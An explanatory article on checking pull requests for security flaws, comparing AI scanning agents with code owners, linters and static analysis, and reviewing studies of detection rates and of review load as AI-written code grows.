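# Using AI agents to scan pull requests for security flaws, compared with code owners, linters and static analysis

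## What is checked before a code change is merged

Software teams keep their code in a repository, which stores the files and the history of every change to them. Developers propose changes to the main copy of the code in a pull request, and rarely edit that copy directly. Colleagues and automated tools check the proposed changes, and someone with permission then merges them into the main copy.

Some of those checks look for security flaws. The people responsible for a part of the code have long read changes to it, and linters and static analysis tools have long searched code for known mistakes. A newer check is the scanning agent, an AI system that reads a code change, looks up what it needs elsewhere in the code, and reports security flaws. AI checks on pull requests are now ordinary commercial products. GitHub, a widely used host for repositories, released one in October (*AI Scan for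 pull requests generally available*, 2026). A month later, Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, reported on the AI company Anthropic's test release of agents that review, repair and in some cases approve pull requests.

### A flaw in three lines

Suppose a developer is adding a search box to a billing website, so that customers can look up their own invoices by title. The change includes these lines of Python:

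```python
title = request.args["title"]
sql = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + user + "' AND title = '" + title + "'"
db.execute(sql)
```

The code takes whatever the visitor typed, joins it into a command in the database language SQL, and sends that command to the database. With an ordinary title the search works. But a visitor can type `x' OR 'a'='a` instead. The apostrophe after the x closes the quoted title early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command, and for a customer called kim the condition becomes:

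```sql
customer = 'kim' AND title = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition holds for every row in the table, and the visitor receives every customer's invoices. This attack is usually called SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, demonstrates it on a similar query. On databases that accept several commands at once, a visitor can also append one that deletes the records.

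The standard repair is a parameterized query, which sends the command and the typed text to the database separately, so the database treats the text only as data. Stripping out apostrophes is a worse repair, which lowers the risk but, as MITRE points out, also mangles names like O'Reilly.

A vulnerability, or security flaw, is a weakness in a system, its procedures or its implementation that someone could exploit or trigger. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary page from the US standards institute, collects more than a dozen definitions, most with essentially this meaning. A misspelt label on the search box is a mistake but not a vulnerability, because an attacker can't exploit it.

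The search could also be insecure without any strange input. If the developer had left out the condition on `customer`, anyone with an account could read anyone's invoices using well-formed commands. This would be an access-control flaw, which lets someone see or do something the application should not allow. The code would look ordinary, and a reader would have to know that invoices are private to spot the flaw. Both kinds of flaw are common enough to matter. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second and missing authorization fourth, up from ninth the year before.

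### From branch to merge

The developer first makes a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't change the main code, and saves the change there in one or more commits. Checking can start at this stage. *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a command in Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, that reviews changes before they leave the developer's machine and could flag a search much like this one.

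Next the developer opens a pull request. Reviewers mostly work from its diff, the list of lines it adds, removes or changes. GitHub computes the diff from the last commit that the branch shares with the main code, so it leaves out anything colleagues have merged since then. The developer can mark the pull request as a draft while work continues. Nobody can merge a draft and, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*, the site does not yet ask code owners to review it.

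Opening the pull request normally starts the automated checks. A continuous integration system, which builds and tests the code after each change, often runs several scanners as well. A linter checks the code, usually one file at a time, against fixed rules about style and common errors. Static analysis examines code without running it, following data through the program to find known kinds of flaws, such as a route from a search box to a database command. GitHub's static analysis tool, CodeQL, builds a model of the code and queries that model for vulnerability patterns.

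Two narrower scanners often run at this point too. A dependency scanner checks the outside packages the code relies on against a list of known vulnerabilities, and a secret scanner looks for passwords and access keys left in the code.

A scanning agent can start at the same time. It reads the diff, investigates anything suspicious by looking through the rest of the repository, and posts its findings on the pull request, often with a suggested fix. The findings look much like a colleague's comments to the developer.

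People also review the change. A file in the repository lists code owners, the people or teams responsible for certain paths, and GitHub asks the owners of any changed file for a review once the pull request is out of draft. Reviewers can comment on particular lines, request changes or approve the pull request, which records their sign-off. If a reviewer spots a query built by joining strings, the developer replaces it and pushes a new commit, and the checks run again on the new version.

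Once everyone is satisfied, someone with write permission merges the pull request, or GitHub merges it automatically if the developer has chosen that option. Busy repositories often have a merge queue, which tests each pull request together with the latest main code and the pull requests ahead of it, because two changes that pass separately can still fail when combined.

### How advice becomes a condition of merging

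By default, nearly all of these checks are advisory. In a repository without rules, a developer with write permission could merge the invoice search despite a red warning about SQL injection on the page. An administrator makes a check binding by attaching a rule to the branch. GitHub has two systems for this, branch protection rules and rulesets, which overlap heavily. The table lists the conditions that matter most for security, drawn from GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*.

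| What the team requires | When GitHub refuses the merge |
|---|---|
| A required check | The check has failed or has not finished |
| A number of approvals | Too few people with write permission have approved |
| Code-owner review | No owner of the changed code has approved |
| Code scanning results | A chosen tool reports an alert of a set severity, is still running, or is missing from the repository |
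| Resolved comments | Somebody's comment is still open |

These rules are looser than they look. A required check can pass without examining anything, because a skipped job reports success and so does not block the merge, according to GitHub's *Status checks*. If a team configures its security job to skip certain folders, a pull request that changes only those folders passes the check. Anyone with write permission can also set the result of any check by hand, unless the rule accepts that result only from one chosen app. Administrators are exempt from branch protection unless the team turns on a setting that includes them, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. Rulesets instead list the people, teams and apps that may bypass them.

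A reviewer approves the diff as it stands at that moment, but the developer may push more commits afterwards. A team can set GitHub to cancel approvals whenever the diff changes, or to require approval from someone other than the last person to push. GitHub recommends cancelling approvals for teams that worry about "hijacked" pull requests, in which unreviewed code is added after approval. With that setting, reviewers have to approve again after every small correction.

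The code scanning rule has a gap that matters more for security than the others. According to GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection*, an alert blocks a merge only if every line it points to is in the diff. If the dangerous query had sat unused in an old file for years and the pull request only connected a search box to it, an alert on the old lines would not stop the merge, even though the pull request exposed the flaw to visitors.

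The authority of AI checks under these rules varies by product and setting. GitHub's AI Scan cannot fail the code scanning check or block a merge. Its findings appear beside those of CodeQL, with a label to tell them apart. Outsiders usually propose changes from forks, which are personal copies of a repository. GitHub does not run AI Scan on pull requests from forks, so it leaves out the contributors a public project's maintainers know least about.

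GitHub also treats Copilot's general code review, a separate feature, as a comment by default. But GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced a setting, still in public preview that September, which counts Copilot's approval toward the required number. New commits cancel that approval, as they would a person's. Anthropic's product follows a written policy that the team keeps in a file in the repository, specifying which changes the agent may approve and which need a person. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic advises most customers to run the product in an observe-only mode before they make the agent's approval a condition of merging.

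Approval rules also have to account for coding agents, which are AI systems that can write or change code and open pull requests. When a developer gives Copilot a task and Copilot opens the pull request, GitHub does not count that developer's approval toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it. This is presumably because the developer who set the task is close to being the author.

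### What makes a scanner an agent

People use the word "agent" loosely. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Its tools might search text, open files or run programs. It works in a loop because it receives the result of each step before it chooses the next.

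Someone could instead paste the diff into the same model and ask once whether it is secure. The model would then have only the diff to work from. Suppose the invoice search first passes the typed title through a function called `clean`, which is defined in a file that the pull request does not change. The search is safe if `clean` accepts only titles from a fixed list, but unsafe if it only trims spaces. The diff shows the call to `clean` but not the function's code, so the model would have to guess whether the search is safe.

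An agent can search the repository for `clean`, open the file and read the function. If the code is still hard to follow, and the team has given the agent somewhere safe to run programs, the agent can write a short test that submits the hostile title and see which invoices come back. If the test crashes because of a missing setting, the agent can add it and run the test again.

Most repositories are too big to paste whole into the question. Even when the text fits, Anthropic's engineers report that models recall details less accurately as the amount of text grows. An agent keeps the text short by looking things up as needed, but this is slower. The same engineers, whose company sells such agents, acknowledge that an agent without good guidance can misuse its tools and spend time on fruitless searches. A scanner that is an agent can find out what `clean` does, but whether it will do so on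 a given run has to be tested.

### Counting right and wrong findings

A finding is any flaw a scanner reports, real or not. If `clean` restricts titles to a fixed list, a finding of SQL injection in the invoice search is a false positive.

Two figures describe how well a scanner does. Precision is the share of its findings that are real flaws. Recall is the share of the real flaws that it finds. Say a body of code contains 8 real flaws, and a scanner reports 10 findings, of which 6 are real:

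- precision = 6 / 10 = 60%, with 4 false positives
- recall = 6 / 8 = 75%, with 2 flaws missed

Precision and recall each mean little alone. A scanner that flagged every line of the program would have perfect recall and almost no precision, while one that reported only the most glaring of the 8 flaws would have 100% precision and 12.5% recall. Recall is much harder to measure than precision, because it requires knowing about all 8 flaws, including the 2 that the scanner missed, rather than just checking its 10 findings. No team has a complete list of the flaws in its own live code.

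The effect of a false positive depends on whether the scanner is a required check. If its findings are only advice, each of the 4 wrong ones takes a developer time to read and dismiss. If the check is required, any one of them can hold up a sound change until someone with the authority to overrule it has looked.

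## What code owners, linters and static analysis catch and miss

Before scanning agents existed, a change like the invoice search could get past a code owner, a linter and a static analysis tool and into the main code. Teams still use all three, and each misses different flaws. A code owner may know that invoices are private and still overlook a badly built query. Static analysis is good at finding badly built queries but can't determine which customers should see which invoices.

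### How code gets an owner

The ownership file, called CODEOWNERS, dates from 2017, according to GitHub's *Introducing code owners* (2017). A short one for the billing website might look like this:

```
*                   @acme/web
/billing/           @acme/payments
/billing/images/
/.github/           @acme/security
```

Each line has a path pattern followed by the people or teams who own the matching files. For each changed file, GitHub uses the last pattern that matches. The file `/billing/search.py` matches the top two lines, so GitHub requests a review from the payments team, not the web team. A picture in `/billing/images/` matches a line with no owner, so anyone with write permission can approve a change to it.

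The last line covers the folder that holds the CODEOWNERS file. GitHub's *About code owners* recommends giving that file an owner, since otherwise a developer could change who owns what without an owner's approval. GitHub also reads the file from the branch that the pull request would change, so a developer can't avoid an owner's review by removing that owner in the same pull request.

It is easy to make a mistake in a CODEOWNERS file without noticing. If somebody adds `*.py @acme/web` at the bottom, the web team becomes the owner of every Python file, and the payments team stops getting review requests for the invoice search. GitHub also skips any line with invalid syntax, and it assigns nobody when the named person lacks write permission.

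When an administrator requires code owner approval, approval from any one of the owners listed on a line of the CODEOWNERS file is enough. Listing more owners spreads the work among more people but doesn't require a second review.

*Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) found a CODEOWNERS file in 675 of the 10,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars. The median file had two rules, and in 244 repositories the only rule was an asterisk, which assigns every file to the same owners.

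The researchers looked at the latest merged pull request that changed an owned file in each of 162 of these repositories. An owner had reviewed, approved or merged it in 42% of the repositories where the code owners file covers nearly everything, and in 38% of those where it covers very little. The researchers did not record which repositories required owner approval. Presumably most of the pull requests that no owner touched came from repositories where approval was requested but not required. Some owners may also have been missed because they belonged to teams whose membership outsiders can't see.

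In the year after repositories adopted a code owners file, named owners did 26% more review work per pull request than in the year before. Total human reviewing per pull request hardly changed, so the file mostly shifted work from other people to the owners. It is also unclear how well owners know the code, since 79% of the individuals named were not among their repository's 100 most frequent committers. Lulla and colleagues checked some of them by hand and found that many did more reviewing than coding.

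### How often reviewers notice a flaw

An ownership file only sends a change to a person and doesn't ensure that anyone notices the flaw. Two online experiments from the University of Zurich give the most direct numbers on whether reviewers notice flaws.

In the earlier study, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a Java change of about 140 lines that managed employees' vacations, without mentioning security. Eighty people got a version with a SQL injection flaw much like the one in the invoice search, and 52 of them (65%) found it. The other 66 got a version that accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which a user could exploit for gain. Only 14 (21%) found that flaw.

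Both flaws come from trusting input, and both were visible in the diff. The obvious difference is that SQL injection is a well-known attack, and reviewers who caught it often said they had seen it before. Reviewers found SQL injection 52 times out of 80 (65%) and the other flaw 14 times out of 66 (21%), so they were about three times as likely to find SQL injection. The paper's figure of seven times is a ratio of odds.

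The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and another 7 found the negative-number flaw. Sixty of the 146 participants never found the flaw in the code they reviewed.

Some of those who succeeded on the second look said they had not been thinking about security on the first. A follow-up study, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested this by giving 150 reviewers a 160-line Java change that handled user registration. The change had two flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log, and it hashed passwords with MD5, an old and broken algorithm. Hashing scrambles passwords so that the site need not store the originals. Different groups of reviewers got different instructions.

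| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 | 7 |
| A request to look for security issues | 41 | 19 | 25 |
| The request and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 | 20 |
| The request and a 7-item checklist fitted to this change | 41 | 19 | 28 |

A one-sentence instruction to look for security problems raised detection of the logged password from 3% to 46%. The paper's headline figure of "eight times" is again an odds ratio. Adding a checklist brought no statistically significant further improvement, even when the checklist was short and every item applied to the change. An automatic review request to a code owner doesn't ask for a security review, so it seems worth adding that instruction, which is free. The experiment doesn't show whether the instruction would still work after a reviewer had seen it on 300 pull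 requests.

These percentages may also not apply to code owners because the participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code on a researcher's website. An owner who has worked on the billing code for years might do better, particularly on flaws that depend on knowing who should have access to what, while an owner with ten other reviews waiting might do worse. The diff also contained everything needed to spot the flaws, which is often not true of real changes.

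Evidence on code review from real projects is mixed. According to Braz and colleagues, Thompson and Wagner concluded from a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects that code review reduces security bugs, while di Biase and colleagues found that only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, concerned possible security flaws. Both findings can be true, because even a few security comments may help a project avoid some flaws.

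### What a linter matches

Of the 33 reviewers who got no instruction about security, 26 missed the MD5 flaw. This is the sort of mistake a linter handles well. In Python it might look like this:

```python
stored = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

A linter first parses the code into a tree that shows how the parts fit together. Here the tree contains an assignment, and inside it a call to the function `md5` from the module `hashlib`. A rule can then be as simple as "report every call to `hashlib.md5`". Bandit, a linter for security mistakes in Python, has a similar rule.

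Unlike a text search for "md5", a rule that works from the syntax tree ignores comments that mention MD5, and it can still match when the developer has imported the function under another name. But it matches only the forms its author thought of. In the code that Braz and colleagues used, the name "MD5" was in a constant near the top of the class, so a rule that looked for the name only inside the call would have missed it.

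Linters run very quickly. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep, which searches code for patterns, over 1,355 Python files in 77 seconds. A linter also gives the same findings whenever it applies the same rules to the same code, so a developer who fixes the line can be sure the warning will go away. This makes it easy to use as a required check.

A rule can't tell what a piece of code is for. A program might use MD5 to find duplicate photographs, which is harmless, but its syntax tree would contain the same call as a program that uses MD5 for security. Python lets the developer add `usedforsecurity=False` to the call, which stops Bandit from flagging it. This removes the false positive, but Bandit doesn't check whether the developer's claim is true.

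The same limit applies to the invoice search. A linter rule that reports every SQL command built by joining strings would catch the flaw. It would also report a query that adds a table name the developer typed two lines earlier, which no visitor can influence. To tell the two apart, a tool has to work out where the joined text came from.

### How static analysis follows data

The usual method is taint tracking. Its rules define sources, where untrusted data enters the program; sinks, where such data would do damage; and sanitizers, which make it safe. The tool marks data from a source as tainted, follows it through the program, and reports any route that reaches a sink without passing through a sanitizer.

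On the invoice search the tracking goes like this:

1. `request.args["title"]` is a source, since the visitor controls it, so the tool marks its value as tainted.
2. The code assigns that value to `title`, which becomes tainted too.
3. The code joins `title` into `sql`. One tainted piece is enough to taint the whole string.
4. `db.execute(sql)` runs the string as a database command. That is a sink, so the tool reports a flaw and lists the steps that led there.

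Semgrep lets a team write such a rule in a few lines:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: visitor-text-in-sql
    mode: taint
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Text from the request becomes part of a SQL command
    pattern-sources:
      - pattern: request.args[...]
    pattern-sanitizers:
      - pattern: clean(...)
    pattern-sinks:
      - patterns:
          - pattern: db.execute($SQL, ...)
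          - focus-metavariable: $SQL
```

The last two lines restrict the sink to the first argument of `db.execute`, which is the command itself. A parameterized query passes the visitor's text as a separate, harmless argument, so a rule that treated every argument as dangerous would keep reporting the flaw after the developer had fixed it.

CodeQL uses the same three ideas, but each rule is a query written in CodeQL's own programming language, which the tool runs against a database it builds from the code. It can track data within one function or across the whole program. Tracking across the program finds more but takes longer. If `clean` is in another file, a tool that tracks data only within a function depends on someone having listed `clean` correctly, while a tool that tracks data across the program can examine what `clean` does.

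### Where the wrong answers come from

No tool can work out exactly what every program will do, so taint tracking approximates, which causes both false alarms and missed flaws. For example, when a tool can't read a library function's code, it has to assume whether tainted text is still tainted after passing through the function. Treating the text as tainted produces false alarms, while treating it as safe causes the tool to miss some real flaws.

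False positives also come from paths the program can never take. Suppose the program reads the visitor's title only in preview mode and runs the query only outside preview mode. A tool that ignores those conditions will still report that the title can reach the query. A tool may also raise a false alarm when a safety check is missing from its rules. For example, if `clean` accepts only titles from a fixed list but nobody has declared it a sanitizer, the tool may keep treating its output as tainted.

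When static analysis misses a flaw, the cause is often a gap in a rule's lists. For example, a visitor might save a malicious title to the database, and another page might later insert it into a query. A rule that doesn't list the database as a source won't report the flaw.

Static analysis can also miss a vulnerability when the code contains a safety check that doesn't work properly. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) describes code that was supposed to redirect visitors only to addresses at example.com. The check could let through `https://example.com@evil.com`, which a browser opens at evil.com because it treats everything before the @ sign as a user name. The static analysis tools used in the study did not flag this flaw.

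Access-control flaws are harder to catch because they often involve no dangerous flow. If the developer parameterizes the invoice query but leaves out the condition on `customer`, the visitor's text never becomes part of the command. Taint tracking correctly reports no dangerous flow, but it misses the access-control flaw.

Custom rules can close some of these gaps. A team can declare its own functions as sources, sinks or sanitizers, as the Semgrep rule above does with `clean`. It can also turn a local convention into a rule, for example by reporting any page in the billing folder that doesn't call the team's `require_customer` function. This would catch a forgotten check, but not a check for the wrong customer. Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date, and a mistaken rule can hide a real flaw. For example, if `clean` only trims spaces, the rule above would hide the injection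 it was written to find.

### Five tools on commits that introduced vulnerabilities

*An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) tested tools on the commits that had introduced real vulnerabilities into real projects. Such commits are much closer to the code a tool scans in a pull request than the finished programs or invented examples used in most tests of static analysis.

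The researchers started from a collection of commits that earlier studies had traced back from published fixes. They kept commits in C or C++ that had a recorded vulnerability type, that they could compile, and that changed at least one of the same source files as the fix. This left 815 commits from 92 projects, which contributed to 319 known vulnerabilities. They counted a function as vulnerable if both the original commit and the fix had changed it, and found at least one such function in 697 of the commits.

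They then ran five free tools with the settings their developers recommend. Flawfinder mostly looks for risky function names and is close to a linter. CodeQL, Infer and CodeChecker analyse what the code does, and Cppcheck mixes the two approaches.

| Tool | Warned somewhere in a vulnerable function | Warned there with the right broad type of flaw | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawfinder | 52% | 38% | 20 seconds |
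| CodeQL | 46% | 11% | 6 minutes |
| Infer | 33% | 6% | 8 minutes |
| CodeChecker | 25% | 4% | 4 minutes |
| Cppcheck | 4% | 1% | 45 minutes |

At least one of the five tools warned in a vulnerable function in 541 of the 697 commits, or 78%. This figure greatly overstates recall, because a tool that warns about every risky function call will often warn somewhere inside a vulnerable function by luck. In a sample of 400 of these warnings checked by hand, only 7% described the vulnerability and pointed to the right line. Another 17% got one of these right, and 76% were unrelated to the vulnerability.

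Some of that 76% may describe other real flaws that nobody has recorded, so 7% isn't quite a measure of precision. But the sample also left out every warning in functions without a known vulnerability, and a developer would have to read those too. I expect a team that switched on all five tools with default settings would stop reading the warnings fairly soon.

The 156 commits that got no warning from any tool were often missed because a rule was too narrow. In one case, a program ran code fetched over an insecure connection. CodeQL's rules for insecure connections looked for particular text patterns or for functions from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but this program checked certificates through Windows. A custom rule could have covered that. The tools did worse on access control. Of the 38 commits in the full set that involved access control flaws, only one got a warning of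 the right type, from CodeQL. These were C and C++ projects, and access control is a much bigger part of the code in websites, but nothing in the result suggests that the tools would do well there.

The warnings helped a little in deciding which functions to review first. A reviewer who read the changed functions from top to bottom would read about 25% of the changed lines before reaching the first vulnerable function. Starting with the functions that had the most CodeQL warnings per line cut this by 13%, to roughly 22% of the lines. Ranking by the number of Flawfinder warnings was slightly worse than reading from top to bottom, and ranking by the tools' severity ratings helped less than ranking by warnings per line.

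Other tests also found that static analysis tools miss many vulnerabilities. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner tested six tools on released C and C++ programs. The tools missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities, according to Charoenwet and colleagues, who also cite a test of seven tools on Java code by Li and colleagues. Those tools identified the right type of flaw for only 12.7% of the vulnerabilities.

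### CodeQL and Semgrep against human labels

Results are somewhat better for web code, where taint tracking should work best. Firouzi and Ghafari studied 1,080 short Python programs that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks, each designed to prompt one particular flaw. One reviewer checked every program for that flaw. A second reviewer independently checked one program per task, and the two agreed almost completely. They judged 39% of the programs vulnerable.

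| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 67% | 34% |
| Semgrep | 52% | 54% |
| Flaws that both reported | 76% | 30% |

CodeQL found about 140 of roughly 420 vulnerable programs. Semgrep found more, but nearly half of its findings were wrong. Totals can also mislead. Semgrep passed 60% of the programs as secure and the human reviewers passed 61%, but the two sets of programs differed.

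Semgrep alone found 54% of the flaws. Adding CodeQL raised that to only about 58%, because Semgrep had already found most of the 34% that CodeQL found. If merges were blocked only when both tools agreed, false positives would fall to about one finding in four, but 70% of the flaws would get through.

These are small programs with one planted temptation each, and the reviewers judged only that flaw. I suspect recall is lower in a large repository, where the source and the sink may be many files apart.

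### Code that passes and still fails when run

A clean report can mean that the code is safe or that no rule covered the flaw. Pourleyli and colleagues tried to find out how often files with clean reports contain vulnerabilities. Neither Bandit nor Semgrep found anything in 654 of their 1,355 Python files. An AI agent read those 654 files and proposed possible vulnerabilities, and a second agent wrote attacks and ran them in isolated containers. A vulnerability counted as confirmed only if at least three of five attempts demonstrated it. The agents confirmed at least one vulnerability in 83 of the 654 files (12.7%).

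The 12.7% shows that exploitable code can pass both tools, but it is a poor estimate of how often this happens in an ordinary repository. The files came from three collections built for security research, and 88% of the confirmed vulnerabilities came from one collection of deliberately risky code. In the hand-curated collection of ordinary programming tasks, the agents confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected flaws. Both agents also ran on the same model, so the second may have shared the first's mistakes when checking its work. On the other hand, the second agent tested only what the first had suspected, so some flaws in the 654 files probably went untested.

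In many of the confirmed cases, an attacker could make the program use up all its memory or run forever, which is hard to recognise from the code's structure. Others used predictable random numbers where security needed unpredictable ones. Six more had missing authorization, the same type of flaw as the search without its `customer` condition. Neither Bandit nor Semgrep had reported that type in any of the 1,355 files.

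## Why review falls behind when AI writes the code

Suppose the billing website's team has eight code reviewers who can each spend five hours a week on review, for a total of 2,400 minutes. If the team opens 150 pull requests a week, each one gets 16 minutes, enough to read a change like the invoice search and look up what `clean` does. If coding agents raise the number to 750, each gets 3.2 minutes.

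Spending 16 minutes on each of the 750 pull requests, as before, would take 200 hours a week, or 25 hours from each of the eight reviewers. A fivefold increase is steep, but Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has reported one. If the average pull request also grows by half, reviewers have about two minutes for the amount of code that used to get 16.

Hardly any teams record how long people spend reading code, so most don't see the 3.2 minutes directly. Instead, they see pull requests waiting longer, reviewers commenting less, or colleagues merging changes no one else has read.

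### How to tell whether a team is keeping up

Waiting time is the easiest thing to watch. If reviewers can handle 150 pull requests a week and 160 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a week and reaches about 130 after three months. The wait keeps growing as long as more arrive than reviewers can handle, so a steady rise matters more than one slow week.

A short average wait can still hide delays for changes that need substantive review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review: An Enterprise 2x Mandate* (2026) followed one company as AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Late in the study, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, and the wait for human review fell for many of them. But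 the queue for changes that needed substantive review never returned to its earlier speed.

It takes several measures together to catch this:

| Measure | What a rise suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active reviewer | Less time for each change | It ignores the size of the changes |
| Wait for a first review by a person | A growing queue | It falls when easy changes bypass people |
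| Lines changed per pull request | More to read each time | Generated files inflate it |
| Share merged with no independent human review | Changes are bypassing reviewers | A ten-second approval counts as a review |

For the last measure, the team must decide whether a developer who assigns a task to an agent and then approves the result counts as an independent reviewer. GitHub's approval rule for Copilot treats that developer as close to an author, which seems the safer choice for security.

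LinearB's *AI in software development* recommends recording these numbers before a team expands its use of AI, with separate figures for changes written by agents, by developers with AI help and by developers alone. LinearB sells tools for measuring this, but the advice is sound, and a team can follow it using the dates and names already in its repository.

### What companies have measured

The best-known survey comes from DORA, a Google research group that studies how organizations deliver software. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 responses and described AI as amplifying an organization's existing strengths and weaknesses. According to *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025), AI increased the amount of software teams delivered but often reduced stability where their foundations were weak.

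That survey asked people about their work, but the figures on pull requests come mostly from telemetry, the records that development tools keep automatically. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) notes that a 2025 study by Faros, another company that sells engineering measurement, found 98% more merged pull requests and 91% longer reviews.

Faros' later *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) repeated the analysis on a different, larger sample of 22,000 developers. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. At high use, the average pull request was 51% larger, the median wait for a first review was 157% longer, and the median time in review was 441% longer, or more than five times what it had been. Merges with no review by either a person or an agent rose by 31% in relative terms, so a team that used to merge 10 of every 100 pull requests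 unreviewed would now merge about 13.

The direction of these figures is probably right, but their size is unreliable. AI use climbed throughout the two years, so the comparison also reflects anything else that changed over that time. Faros published only statistically significant correlations, which leaves out measures that stayed flat. Some of its numbers are also hard to reconcile. It reports 243% more production incidents per pull request, but only 58% more incidents a month and 16% more merged pull requests per developer. A few extreme teams, or different samples for different measures, may explain the largest figure.

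LinearB's data cover 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. The times below are 75th percentiles, so three-quarters of pull requests took no longer than the time given.

| Who wrote the change | Median lines changed | 75th percentile of lines | Wait for a reviewer | Time in review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent | 89 | 293 | 17.6 hours | 6.4 hours |
| A developer with AI help | 96 | 408 | 8.3 hours | 3.2 hours |
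| A developer alone | 26 | 157 | 3.4 hours | 4.2 hours |

The middle row is the worrying one for security, because changes that developers write with AI help are the largest yet get through review fastest. This is what one would expect if reviewers were skimming, though elapsed hours don't measure reading time and the largest individual changes may not be the ones reviewed fastest. With agents' pull requests, the problem is mostly that nobody picks them up. Teams merged only 33% of AI pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84% of those written without AI. LinearB suggests this is because ownership is unclear, the tasks are low priority and reviewers hesitate over large changes.

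Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026) reports that the company has 76% more pull requests to review, and InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (October 2026) reports that monthly merged changes have more than doubled. Spotify automatically merges changes it considers safe so that people can focus on the rest. It had done this for years with routine maintenance before coding agents arrived. Even so, an automated upgrade of an outside package passed its checks this year and then failed in production, according to Singer, Spotify's head of technology, in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*.

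Reviewers' accounts agree with the telemetry that volume has risen. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 25.9% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers, some of them from its own user community, and reported a "verification bottleneck". Sonar sells code analysis, so it benefits commercially from that conclusion.

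Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily help teams keep up with code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study at a large multinational company, found no correlation between adopting AI review and having less trouble keeping up. Teams under the most pressure may be the ones that adopt it, which could hide a benefit. But there is also evidence that adding review capacity leads to more pull requests. After projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, pull requests from people rose by about 8% and those from bots by about 5%, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026).

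### Why studies of public projects disagree

Public GitHub projects let researchers see individual pull requests, which company averages hide. In the sample used by *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of the merged agent-written pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. Those with at least one review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Bots made some of the fast merges, but the records don't show which ones.

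Merging agent code without human review may have been partly a temporary problem. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to the rate for human-written ones, about 14%. But for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agent pull requests get independent review more often than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author.

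Other results conflict. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent pull requests attract less discussion than human ones and merge several times faster, while *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that agent pull requests attract slightly more discussion and have a longer median time to merge. The samples differ in their mix of agents and projects, which matters a great deal, as the security study below shows. A team would learn more from its own four measures than from any of these averages.

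### Whether AI-written code is less secure

More changes bring more flaws even if AI writes code as safely as people do. Suppose 2% of the billing team's changes contain a security flaw. That is 3 flaws a week at the old volume and 15 at the new one. Suppose also that reviewers catch half the flaws when they have 16 minutes per change and a fifth when they have 3.2. The number of flaws reaching the main code then rises from 1.5 a week to 12. These percentages are invented, but they show how a fivefold rise in changes can produce an eightfold rise in merged flaws. To keep merged flaws at 1.5 a week, the agents would have to introduce flaws at an eighth of the old rate.

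*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested coding agents on real-world programming tasks, checking separately whether their code worked and whether an attacker could exploit it. "Vibe coding" means describing what you want and accepting the agent's code with little or no reading. More than 70% of the working solutions had exploitable flaws, and the researchers judged existing ways of prompting agents to write safer code inadequate. Ordinary functional tests would have missed these flaws because the code worked.

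The 70% isn't comparable with Firouzi and Ghafari's 39% for GPT-4o, which covers both working and broken programs. Neither percentage applies to ordinary pull requests, because security benchmarks use tasks where the agent could make a security mistake. Ordinary pull requests also include changes that usually carry no such risk, such as changing a button's colour.

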